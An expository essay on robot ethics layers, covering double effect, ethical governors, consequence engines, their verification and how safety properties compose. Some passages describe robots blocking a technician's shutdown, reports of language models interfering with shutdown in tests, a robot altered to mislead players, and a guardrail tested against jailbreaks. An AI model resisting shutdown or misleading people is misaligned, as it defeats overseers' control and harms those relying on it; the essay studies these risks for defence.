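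The countries did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.056), and the differences on particular clips may partly reflect who took part. Men made up 69% of the original American sample but 48% of the Japanese one, and the researchers note that men tend to view force more favourably. They also discarded 19% of the American responses and less than 2% of the Japanese ones.

A larger limitation is that the robot in the clips always identifies the attacker correctly and always succeeds. The survey shows that many people accept a self-defence module that works. It included no questions about a robot that pushes the nurse, or one that defends itself or its owner's television.

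### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a principle for judging acts that have both good and bad effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomas Aquinas introduced it to justify killing in self-defence. The defender may foresee the attacker's death but must not intend it or use more violence than necessary.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version of the doctrine with five conditions and formalises the first four in the logic used for Robert. The table applies them to the push in the corridor, assuming the push will break the visitor's wrist.

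| Condition | Formal test, in words | The push |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The act is not forbidden | No prohibition applies | Passes unless a rule forbids pushing visitors |
| C2. Its net benefit exceeds a threshold γ | Add up the values of its effects until a time limit H | Depends on H |
| C3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones | The agent provably intends a good effect, and does not provably intend a bad one | Passes if the robot intends only to protect the nurse |
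| C4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Deleting everything about the people and things in the bad effect does not prevent the good one | Passes |
| C5. The agent would rather not have to act | None | Not tested |

The formula printed for C1 has one negation too many. It is satisfied when the robot cannot prove that the act is *not* forbidden, so a plainly forbidden act passes. There are two ways to repair it, and they have different effects when a module is removed. If the act passes whenever the robot finds no prohibition, uninstalling the module that contains the prohibition lets the act pass. If the robot must prove that the act is not forbidden, uninstalling a module will usually make it permit fewer acts.

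The formula for C2 is

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) for states f that the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) for states f that it ends ] > γ

Here *t* is the time of the act and μ(f, y) is the value of state *f* at moment *y*. Ending a bad state counts as a gain, because the formula subtracts its negative value. But the main benefit of self-defence is preventing an injury. Taken literally, the formula doesn't count this benefit, because the act neither starts nor ends the injury. The paper's trolley simulations ran each scenario with and without the action, and comparing two such runs solves this problem.

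Suppose the visitor's wrist breaks in the first second after the push and counts −2 for every second it stays broken. Without the push, the nurse's jaw would break in the fourth second and count −5 per second. If H is three seconds, pushing scores −6 and doing nothing scores 0, so the push fails the test. If H is ten seconds, pushing scores −20 and doing nothing scores −35, so the push has a net benefit of 15. The engineer who sets H can therefore decide the verdict without changing any fact about the attack.

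C4 is meant to separate a side effect from a means. In one of the trolley simulations, the agent could push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save two people. If we delete the bystander, the trolley kills the two people, so his death was a means and the push fails C4. In the corridor, deleting the visitor also deletes the attack, and the nurse stays unhurt. His broken wrist therefore counts as a side effect, and so would his death if the robot crushed his skull. Since the person harmed in self-defence is usually also the source of the danger, almost any harm to him passes this test. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that overwhelming, lethal force in self-defence uses the harm as a means.

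Of the five conditions, C5 comes closest to necessity, because the paper explains it as the action being unavoidable. Checking C5 requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which the paper leaves to future work. The four formalised conditions alone would let the robot push the visitor even if a shout would have stopped him, so a self-defence module based on them needs a separate check for gentler options. The module must also account for probability, because the formalisation has no way to handle uncertainty and a robot will rarely be certain that it is seeing an attack.

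*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the doctrine to AI that can lock guns. In one simulation, the software proved in under a second that it must lock an attacker's gun. In another, it took 3 seconds to prove that it must not block a shot that kills the attacker and saves four police officers. Both proofs start from statements about what people intend. The paper lists knowledge of a person's intentions as a basic requirement for such an AI, but getting that knowledge in a corridor is much harder than proving something from it.

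### Who may count as an attacker

A reviewer who tests the hospital's self-defence module alone must make assumptions about the people around the robot. A robot that only carries linen never takes hold of anyone, so "a person who strikes hard is attacking" may be a reasonable rule. Then the hospital installs a module for lifting patients out of bed. A frightened patient with dementia hits the robot's arm and grabs the nurse beside it. The self-defence module now classifies the patient as an attacker, although the robot's grip provoked the blows. Robert's detainee became an attacker in much the same way.

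The lifting module also changes what is necessary. The gentlest way to end the struggle is probably to lower the patient back onto the bed, which the robot could not do before. Similarly, a module that unlocks doors might let the nurse in the corridor escape, making the push unnecessary. After either installation, the self-defence module can give the wrong answer even though its code has not changed, because its list of gentler options is out of date.

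A technician who comes to switch the robot off may approach from behind, open a panel and reach for the battery. A module that protects the robot itself could easily classify this as an attack. A module that defends only other people could also prevent the shutdown. If the robot is standing between the nurse and the visitor, switching it off would leave the nurse unprotected, so the module may block the technician's hand. In tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a robot controlled by one might resist even without a self-defence module.

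The hospital could exempt technicians and write that assumption into the module's contract. The robot would then need a way to recognise them, such as a module that reads staff badges. If the badge reader fails, the robot may treat a technician as an attacker again. If the visitor steals a badge, the robot may let him keep hitting the nurse.

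## Ethics as a separate software layer

An *ethical layer* is a separate component that checks the actions a robot's controller proposes and blocks, ranks or replaces them on ethical grounds. Engineers can write the rules once and apply them to the actions proposed by any module. Without this layer, the hospital could add exceptions to its self-defence module for technicians and for patients the robot is lifting, but those exceptions would apply only to that module, and the lifting module would need its own.

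### What goes in and what comes out

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early ethics layer, the *ethical governor*, for military robots. It checks each plan against a list of constraints before the robot acts, and prohibits any plan that violates one. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes two of Arkin's provisions for mistakes. An operator can override the governor, but has to enter credentials, so a later review can establish who did it. The robot also keeps a counter representing guilt, which goes up when the robot learns that it has acted unethically. The higher the counter, the more cautiously the robot acts, but the counter does not record which rule or circumstance was to blame.

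A governor that can only prohibit actions cannot make the robot rescue anyone. Suppose a patient is walking towards an open lift shaft while the robot carries linen the other way. The controller proposes several routes to the laundry. The governor approves them because none would harm anyone, and the patient falls without the robot intervening.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a *consequence engine*, which simulates each action open to the robot and predicts the result for the robot and for the people nearby. In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine scores the danger of each outcome, giving 0 to a safe outcome, 4 to a low-speed collision and 10 to a fall into the hole.

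| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the robot turns right and bumps into the person. A governor that banned all collisions would have prevented this contact.

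The robot could find this rescue because it considered almost everything it could do. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the engine divided the space into a grid and evaluated every move, whereas a later version for Nao robots samples a few options. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe that later version in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. Its simulation module uses models of the robot's controller, the person and the surroundings to predict what each option would lead to. An evaluation module uses these predictions to give each option a single score, and can override the controller's choice.

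The options still came from the controller, which had to include places where the robot could block a person's path. Anyone who moved this layer to another robot would have had to program that robot's controller to generate rescue options too. In Bremner, Dennis and colleagues' *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, the layer has its own planner. If every task from the controller would let the person get too close to danger, the planner adds three points on the person's predicted path, and the layer simulates those as well.

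Bremner and colleagues also replaced the single score with a *belief-desire-intention* reasoner, a program that stores its beliefs as explicit statements and chooses by explicit rules. The reasoner compares tasks first by the person's safety, then by obedience to orders, then by the robot's own safety. A recorder logs the beliefs, the comparisons and the rule behind each choice, so an investigator can reconstruct a decision.

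| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | A plan | Approval or prohibition | Between planning and execution |
| Winfield and colleagues | About 30 possible moves, with the positions of robot and people | A weight for each move | Beside the controller, feeding its choice of action |
| Vanderelst and Winfield | Up to five target positions | A score for each, and sometimes an override | Beside the controller, able to check goals, tasks and movements |
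| Bremner and colleagues | The controller's tasks, plus the layer's own if needed | One task | Between the choice of tasks and the motor commands |

An ethics layer with a planner can start a rescue, but a faulty one can also send the robot towards a person who was in no danger. A faulty governor of Arkin's kind may approve a harmful action or leave the robot standing still, but it never starts a movement itself. The layer with a planner therefore needs checking like any other source of commands on the robot.

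### One decision, step by step

Vanderelst and Winfield tested their ethical layer with two Nao robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot had the layer, and the other stood in for a human. Two small tables, A and B, served as destinations. In the experiment described here, A is dangerous and the stand-in is walking towards it. The ethical robot is on its way to B and has no orders.

About once a second, the robot checks which table the stand-in's head is facing and infers that the stand-in is going there. It then lists its own options: go to A, B, or one of three points on the stand-in's path. It drops any of those points it could not reach before the stand-in.

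For each remaining option, the simulation module extends both robots' paths in straight lines. If the paths bring the robots within half a metre of each other, it assumes that both stop there. It then converts each robot's final distance from the danger, *d* (in metres), into a safety value:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The value is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 a quarter of a metre away, and close to 1 at three quarters of a metre or more. If the stand-in's safety is 0.75 or less, that value is the option's score. Otherwise, the score is the robot's own safety, with a bonus for obeying an order or a penalty for ignoring one. The layer thus follows the order of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which human safety comes before obedience and obedience before self-preservation.

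The distances below are invented, but the scores follow from the published formula.

| Option | Stand-in's distance and safety | Robot's distance and safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to B | 0 m, 0.08 | 2 m, 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Go to A | 0.5 m, 0.92 | 0 m, 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Block the path close to A | 0.8 m, 1.00 | 0.3 m, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Block the path further out | 1.5 m, 1.00 | 1 m, 1.00 | 1.00 |

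The layer selects blocking the path further out and replaces the destination B with the blocking point. The real robot did much the same. It intercepted the stand-in, came closer to the danger than the stand-in did, and then continued to B.

The layer overrides the controller only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2. This margin keeps sensor noise from switching the robot back and forth. Applied literally, the rule can also prevent a rescue. Suppose the two blocking points were 1 metre and 0.8 metres from the danger. Both would score almost exactly 1, so neither would beat the other by 0.2. The layer would not override the controller, and the robot would continue to B while the stand-in walked into danger. In another experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield compared the highest score with the lowest instead, which avoids the problem.

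The other three experiments with this layer also went as intended. The robot avoided a dangerous table when nobody else was at risk, went to it when ordered, and disobeyed an order so that it could stop the stand-in. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of each experiment. The conditions were easy, since the stand-in walked at about 3 centimetres per second and the ethical robot at about 8.

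Bremner and colleagues repeated the four experiments with their own layer, added a fifth, and published one representative run of each. In the fifth, they set a smaller danger zone and added a rule telling the robot to prefer interception points where it would have longer to wait. The robot met the stand-in much closer to the danger but directly on its path, whereas earlier it had arrived late and approached from the side. The waiting time compensated for errors in the simulated walking speeds.

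### Two people in danger at once

The 2014 trials used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The engine ran on a laptop and simulated about 30 possible moves every half second, each 10 seconds into the future. Alone in the arena, the robot always avoided the hole. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot diverted it in every run. Winfield (2025) says this was, to the best of his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, though his 2017 paper with Vanderelst also credits Anderson and Anderson with a robot that had limited moral principles in 2010.

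Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save one, but Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) recounts that it would start towards one stand-in, detect the other and turn, leaving too little time to save either. The successes were due in good part to small differences in starting positions and times, which sometimes made one stand-in's danger apparent first.

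The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. The robot saved nobody in 42% of runs because its engine started afresh every half second and did not take into account that a rescue was already under way. Choices that were each defensible when the engine made them could therefore end in no rescue. Tossing a coin once and sticking to the result would probably have saved more stand-ins, even without settling whom a robot should save.

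### What the proof covered

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking to find out whether the consequence engine always chooses correctly. Their model checker works on Java programs, so they rewrote the engine. The original engine on the e-pucks gave each move a weighted sum of several scores, such as its closeness to the goal and the danger to others. The rewritten engine first keeps only the moves that are best for people, then selects from those the ones that are best for the robot. The original weights gave similar priorities, but the proofs apply to the rewritten engine, not to the software that ran in 2014.

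The researchers first put the engine in a toy world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did confirm the weaker claim that a person does not fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

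A second program calculated each person's probability of falling, which was zero for the first and about 72% for the second. Before either person appears to be in danger, the robot's first move is to the best safe square, a far corner near the goal. From there, the hole blocks its way to the second person. The 72% figure is a poor guide to real robots, which can't cross an arena in one step, but it illustrates a limitation that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so a move that looks harmless can leave the robot with no good move afterwards.

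For their more general result, the researchers removed the grid and gave the engine arbitrary predictions for four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, or the robot does. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine chose an action in which the person was predicted to fall only if the same was true of all the other actions. It chose an action in which the robot was predicted to fall only if every alternative involved a fall for the robot, or a fall or collision for the person.

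Installing a module for carrying trays of full glasses would not invalidate this result, because it doesn't depend on how the world behaves. But the result concerns predictions. If the simulator predicts that a woman will stop at the edge of the hole and she walks on, the engine may choose the wrong action without violating anything that Dennis and colleagues proved. A new module can cause such an error. If the tray-carrying module lowers the robot's top speed and the simulator still uses the old one, the engine will rely on rescues that the robot is too slow to make.

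The proof also took the priorities as given. People always come before the robot, so the robot must accept its own destruction to avoid a minor bump to somebody's leg. An outcome is treated as equally bad in every context. The engine also adds up harms across people, which can lead to odd choices. With the example scores, three people in low-speed collisions count 12 and one person in the hole counts 10, so the engine would let the one person fall. The proof could not reveal this because its predictions never included the same outcome twice for one action.

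Bremner and colleagues brought the proof closer to the software on the robot with a tool that automatically translates the decision module's Python code into a form the model checker can use. With two tasks to compare, the checker examined 1,192 states and confirmed each of three properties, one per Asimov law, in under a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the checker after a week. They then assumed the comparisons were consistent, so that if one task is safer than a second and the second is safer than a third, the first is safer than the third. This reduced the search to about 1.7 million states, and each property took 64 to 76 hours to check.

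The assumption seems sound for distances in an arena. But the robot in their experiments compared up to five tasks (the two objects and the three interception points), and the model checker never handled more than three. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three tasks, which overlooks the two that the controller has already suggested. If the comparisons are consistent, there is little reason to expect problems with five, but the model checker has not verified this.

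### When the layer gets the wrong facts

In the Nao experiments, four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second, and the researchers specified which table was dangerous. A robot in a hospital corridor has to work out positions and dangers for itself. Briggs argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner will produce unethical behaviour if perception gives it the wrong inputs.

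In his example, a robot follows a simple ethical rule that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. It correctly refuses an order to knock down someone else's tower. But when the operator tells it to drive straight ahead, it knocks the tower down, because none of its rules connects driving forward with knocking things over.

The engineers add the missing rule. The operator then claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The engineers teach the robot to trust its own sensors, and the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower. Finally, they make the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after a forbidden order. This stops the trickster, but it also makes the robot useless to people who have forgotten which tower is whose. The ethical rule never changes, and the robot always applies it correctly to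 what it believes.

This can happen without anyone lying. An ethical layer on the household robot would have received the same empty list of people as the walking module, predicted no harm and approved full speed. A layer that infers where a person is going from the direction of her head will make mistakes about anyone who looks at a phone while walking.

### Which properties to ask for

Before anyone can prove that an ethics module is correct, someone has to define "correct". People disagree about many dilemmas, so there is often no agreed answer to check the module against. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use an example from their own work to argue that, if the module is instead checked against a written account of what the people affected say they value, those people's approval of the account is not enough.

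One example is a smart home that controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. Its rules use a version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Having the lights on counts as −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe counts as +10. If there is a fire at night, people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on is then a bad effect that serves as a means to their escape, so the rules forbid it and the house does not evacuate anyone.

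Each line of the example looks reasonable, and the researchers had missed the consequence. The original system's developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect of the escape rather than a means to it. That works for the light bill, but it suggests that the verdict can depend on how the engineer models the chain of causes.

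Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. The first is whether the software correctly implements its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least bad option according to that theory. The proofs about the consequence engine are of this kind, and the smart home would pass such a check, since it followed its theory. The second is whether the engineers chose the right rules, which they can test on scenarios with a clear answer. For example, a smart home should evacuate people from a fire by day or by night. In an earlier project, Dennis and Fisher checked that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would use a public road only when no empty field was available.

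Scenarios seem the more useful check for a robot with installed modules, because they can include what a new module makes possible. Nobody would think to test whether the layer lets the robot keep hold of a patient who is hitting it until the hospital installs the lifting module, so someone has to add that scenario then. A layer that passed all the old scenarios may fail the new one. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report when those values conflict with ordinary ethics.

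### A part that someone can take out

A separate layer has practical advantages. Engineers can inspect it without reading the rest of the robot's software, as Dennis and colleagues did. They can reuse it on another robot that can supply the predictions it needs, and replace it when the rules change. None of this is easy when the ethics are part of a large neural network.

The same separation makes the layer easy to remove. The 2014 robot could work normally without its consequence engine. A hospital whose robot kept stopping could remove the layer, and the robot would still deliver linen. An ethical substrate would at least make removal harder, because it is part of the base software.

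There are other risks besides removal. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) set up a version of the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and one Nao played the human. The other Nao had an ethical layer and information about which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one, and it predicted the result of each option for both robots.

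The ethical version left the player alone when the player was heading for the correct button, and otherwise pointed out the correct one. After a small alteration, the robot became competitive, ignoring the player and going to the winning button itself. After another, it became aggressive. It directed a player who was about to win to the wrong button and did nothing for one who was about to lose, although it gained nothing by doing so.

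Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who can build an ethical robot can also build an unethical one, because a robot must know what harms people whether it is meant to protect them or hurt them. They considered making each robot authenticate its rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check fails, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They hold that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that regulation and legislation are needed.

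Their experiment is better evidence for the claim about knowledge than for a case against separate layers. A robot whose ethics came from training would also need to predict what people want, and someone could retrain it. A separate layer is probably easier to change, because the person changing it knows where to look. An inspector also knows where to look, and can compare the installed layer with an approved copy.

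### Guardrails for language models

Most of these layers are about ten years old and chose among a few positions in a small arena. A language model that controls a robot can receive any request in ordinary words and produce a plan that no engineer listed in advance. Recent safety layers therefore also use a language model to work out what a general rule requires in a particular place.

RoboGuard, which a group at the University of Pennsylvania presented in 2025, checks and corrects a robot's plans in two stages. First, a language model that never sees the user's request turns a fixed set of safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings into constraints in temporal logic. This is a logic for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. For example, if a rule forbids blocking emergency exits and the description lists door 3 as one, the constraint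 might be that the robot never stops at door 3. An algorithm then compares the proposed plan with the constraints and changes the plan as little as possible to satisfy them.

The developers tested RoboGuard against *jailbreaks*, requests designed to trick a language model into ignoring its restrictions. They report that the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out fell from over 92% to under 3%. The design resembles Arkin's governor, except that a language model first translates the rules into constraints. The algorithm can guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints, but no proof covers the translation. If the description omits that door 3 is an emergency exit, the robot may park in front of it, as Briggs would have predicted.

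Google DeepMind has written its rules for robots as a *robot constitution*, a list in ordinary language that a model uses to choose or judge actions. An early version, in a 2024 system called AutoRT, ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. As further safeguards, the robots stopped if the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

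In 2025 the company released the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test situations based partly on hospital injury reports, along with a method for generating and amending constitutions automatically. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none.

A constitution is easier to read and replace than any of the earlier layers, since changing it means editing a text. But the text affects the robot only through the model that interprets it, which may be the same model that plans the robot's actions. If the owner installs a newer model and keeps the constitution, the 84.3% figure no longer applies, and someone has to test the new pair.

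## Which properties survive composition

Suppose a hospital robot has an arm on a wheeled base. The arm module limits the hand to 0.25 metres per second relative to the base, and the base module limits the base to 0.5 metres per second. The hospital limits the hand to 0.6 metres per second over the ground, because a faster hand could injure someone. If the arm reaches forward while the base drives forward, the hand can move at 0.75 metres per second over the ground, which exceeds the hospital's limit even though each module stays within its own.

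A test could easily miss this. With both modules at full speed, the hand exceeds the limit only when the angle between the arm's movement and the base's is less than about 79 degrees. If the arm reaches sideways while the base drives forward, the hand moves at about 0.56 metres per second, which the hospital allows.

The modules' own speed limits did survive the combination. Together, the two limits ensure that the hand never exceeds 0.75 metres per second over the ground, which would have been enough if the hospital had allowed 0.8. The hospital's limit is 0.6, so someone has to slow one of the modules down, for example by limiting the base to 0.35. Neither module's developer had a reason to do this, because the hospital's limit applies to the sum of the speeds.

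### When a safety property carries over

A module's safety property still holds in the combined robot if the property concerns only what that module controls and no other module can override that module's outputs or break its assumptions.

To see why, suppose the hand did exceed 0.25 metres per second relative to the base in the combined robot. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment, so there must have been a first moment when the hand was too fast. Until then, the arm module had received only inputs that its proof allowed for, and its commands alone had determined how the arm moved. But the proof covers every such sequence of inputs and shows that the hand stays within the limit. The violation therefore cannot happen, however many other modules the robot has.

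The same argument can be made with sets of traces, where a *trace* is the state-by-state record of one run of a system. The proof about the arm module covers every trace that could occur in any surroundings that meet its assumptions. The other modules are one example of such surroundings, so the combined robot can produce only some of those traces. If no trace covered by the proof contains a violation, no trace of the combined robot does.

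The conditions can fail in ordinary ways. The arm module alone does not control the hand's speed over the ground, because the base's movement also affects it. A remote-control module that publishes directly to the arm's motors could move the hand at 1 metre per second, whatever the arm module commands.

Broken assumptions are harder to find. Suppose the proof assumed that the arm never carries more than 2 kilograms, and the hospital installs a fetching module that picks up a 6-kilogram crate of water. When the arm lowers the crate, the motors can't hold it back, and the hand drops faster than the arm module commanded. An engineer who examined only the messages between the modules and their shared settings would not find the problem, because the fetching module broke the assumption through the weight of the crate. Robert's improved self-defence module failed in much the same way, through the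 pressure of a prisoner's wheels.

### Liveness and vetoes

Suppose a robot has a linen module that guarantees clean linen eventually reaches the ward, and an ethical layer that blocks any movement that would bring the robot within a metre of a person. The corridor is narrow and people sit along it day and night, so the layer blocks every route the linen module proposes. Each veto is correct, but together they prevent the linen from ever arriving.

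The linen module's guarantee relied on the assumption that the robot would eventually carry out the module's commands. Most liveness properties of a robot need a similar assumption. The arm module can usually stay within its speed limit on its own, but the linen module can't deliver anything without a charged battery, working motors and an arbiter that sometimes lets its commands through.

There is also no moment at which the layer breaks the linen module's assumption, since the robot might still get through after the next veto. The argument about a first violation needs such a moment, so it does not apply here.

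Changing the modules' priorities doesn't solve the problem. If the linen module could overrule the layer after ten vetoes, the linen would arrive, but the robot would pass within a metre of people. In a corridor that never clears, no arbiter can get the linen delivered and keep the robot a metre from people, so the engineers have to weaken one requirement. For example, they could require that within 20 minutes either the linen arrives or a nurse receives an alert. The robot can meet this requirement in a crowded corridor if the layer doesn't also block alerts.

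Safety properties carry over more easily than other properties. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, consider it unsatisfying to prove only these, because a system that does nothing has every safety property. Their main point holds for robots, although a robot may sometimes violate a safety property by doing nothing. A humanoid that switches off its motors may fall on someone, and a robot parked in front of a fire exit may be unsafe if it stays there.

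### Modules that rely on each other

Two modules may each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose the arm module keeps a tray of glasses level as long as the base does not brake hard. The base module avoids hard braking as long as the tray stays level, because sliding glasses would shift the robot's weight and force the base to brake hard. Concluding from these two guarantees that the tray stays level and the base never brakes hard seems circular.

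*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small programs to show when circular reasoning works. The variables *c* and *d* both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies the value of *c* into *d*. The first program guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees that *d* is always 0 if *c* is always 0. When the programs run together, both variables stay at 0, so the circular reasoning gives the right answer.

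The same circular reasoning fails if "is always 0" is replaced with "eventually equals 1". The first program guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1 if *d* eventually does, and the second guarantees that *d* eventually equals 1 if *c* eventually does. By that reasoning, both variables would eventually equal 1, but the programs are the same as before, and both variables stay at 0 for ever.

The reasoning works for "always 0" because one of the variables would have to change first. If *c* changed first, *c*'s program would have violated its guarantee while *d* was still 0 and its assumption still held. The same is true of *d*, so neither can change first. Failing to reach 1, by contrast, does not happen at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

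Another difficulty is that the tray could tip at the same instant as the base brakes hard, so each module's developers could blame the other module. In their earlier paper, Abadi and Lamport wrote each specification as "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", applied to the whole run. They later pointed out that a module could satisfy this by violating its guarantee first, if its surroundings violated the assumption afterwards. For example, a base module that braked hard at noon would still meet its specification if the tray tipped five minutes later.

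Their 1995 version requires the guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption. This makes the circular argument an ordinary proof by induction. At the start, the tray is level and the base is at rest. If both guarantees have held through some step, both assumptions have too, so both guarantees must hold at the next step. The tray therefore never tips, and the base never brakes hard.

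A robot can fail in the same way as the programs that never reach 1. Suppose one module opens an automatic door once the base starts moving towards it, and the base module starts moving once the door is open. Each module eventually does its part if the other does, but neither acts first, so the robot waits in front of the closed door for ever.

The 1993 theorem requires the *assumptions* to be safety properties, but the guarantees may still include liveness properties. For example, a linen module may guarantee that the linen eventually arrives, on the assumption that nothing ever blocks its way for more than ten minutes.

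Deadlines can also reveal the problem at the door. Suppose the door module must open the door within five seconds, assuming that the base starts moving within five seconds, and the base module has the reverse specification. Both specifications are now safety properties. If the door is still closed and the base still at rest when the five seconds end, both modules miss their deadlines at the same step. The door module's assumption still held one step earlier, so the door should have been open. A door module that waits for the base therefore fails its own check, and engineers can discover this before they connect it to anything. They then have to make at least one module act without waiting for the other.

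This difficulty does not arise when dependencies between modules run in only one direction. Cardoso and colleagues could pass an "eventually" guarantee from their inspection rover's obstacle detector to its planner and then to its decision-making component, because none of the three relied on a later one.

When the modules' guarantees depend on each other in a loop, other proof rules can establish liveness, but the engineer has to supply extra steps or statements that break the circle. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines several rules that never prove anything false and finds that they can't prove some true properties of combined systems, typically liveness properties. If an engineer can't derive a property from the modules' separate guarantees, the robot may still have it, and the engineer may have to examine the combined system directly.

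### Secrets and comparisons between runs

The requirement that no secret leaks differs from all of these because a single run usually isn't enough to tell whether the robot has violated it. Suppose a robot brings medicine to three rooms. One of its modules stores the patients' diagnoses, and visitors in the corridor can see the order in which the robot goes to the rooms. If it goes to room 12 first, whether this leaks anything depends on what the robot would have done if the diagnoses had been different.

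A well-known version of the requirement is *noninterference*. It says that what people with access to secrets do makes no difference to what people without access can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain how this differs from safety and liveness. A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every one of its traces is in *P*. Safety and liveness properties are of this kind. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable *sets* of traces. If *T* is the set of all traces that a system can produce, the two definitions are:

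- The system has the trace property if *T* ⊆ *P*.
- The system has the hyperproperty if *T* ∈ **H**.

For example, "the average response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property, since one can check each run separately. "The average response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

An ethics module might also have to guarantee a hyperproperty. For example, the hospital might require the robot to respond equally fast to two patients who differ only in ethnicity. A record of one run can't show a violation, because the violation is a difference in response time between two runs.

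The argument that a smaller set of traces is still safe fails for many hyperproperties. Suppose the medicine robot can visit its three rooms in any order, whatever the diagnoses. The hospital then installs a scheduling module that sends the robot to the sickest patient first. The old robot could have made every run that the new one makes, so every trace property survives, but a visitor can now tell who is sickest. Clarkson and Schneider give a smaller example, a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, but it reveals the secret.

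Some hyperproperties do survive this narrowing. Suppose the hospital requires that any two runs that look the same to a visitor at the start also look the same afterwards. The scheduling module only removes runs, which can't create a pair that differs, so it could not break this requirement. But the original robot would not have met the requirement, because it could visit the rooms in different orders. To meet it, the robot would have needed a fixed order, such as by room number.

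Secrecy can also fail when engineers connect components that each keep their secrets. Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes an encryption device with two secret inputs, H1 and H2. The device combines them with a random key and sends the result to a public output, L. It also sends a copy of the key to a secret output, H3. In a version with single bits, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, the public output is

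L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ key

The key is random, so L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret inputs are. If someone connects H3 back to H2, the formula becomes L = H1 ⊕ key ⊕ key. The two copies of the key cancel, so the public output is exactly H1, even though the connection only joined one secret channel to another.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, explain Daryl McCullough's version of noninterference for systems that can respond to the same inputs in different ways. If secret inputs are inserted or deleted in any trace of the system, it must be possible to get another trace the system could produce by changing only the secret outputs. Someone who sees only the public events can therefore never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough showed that connecting two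 systems with this property can produce a system without it.

When two systems are connected, one system's secret outputs may be the other's secret inputs. If the first system changes its outputs to hide a secret, the second may have to change its own outputs in response. If those outputs go back to the first system, it has to adjust again, and there may be no set of adjustments that suits both. Without a loop, the adjustments stop at the last system in the chain. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and also gave a way to preserve it when connecting systems with feedback.

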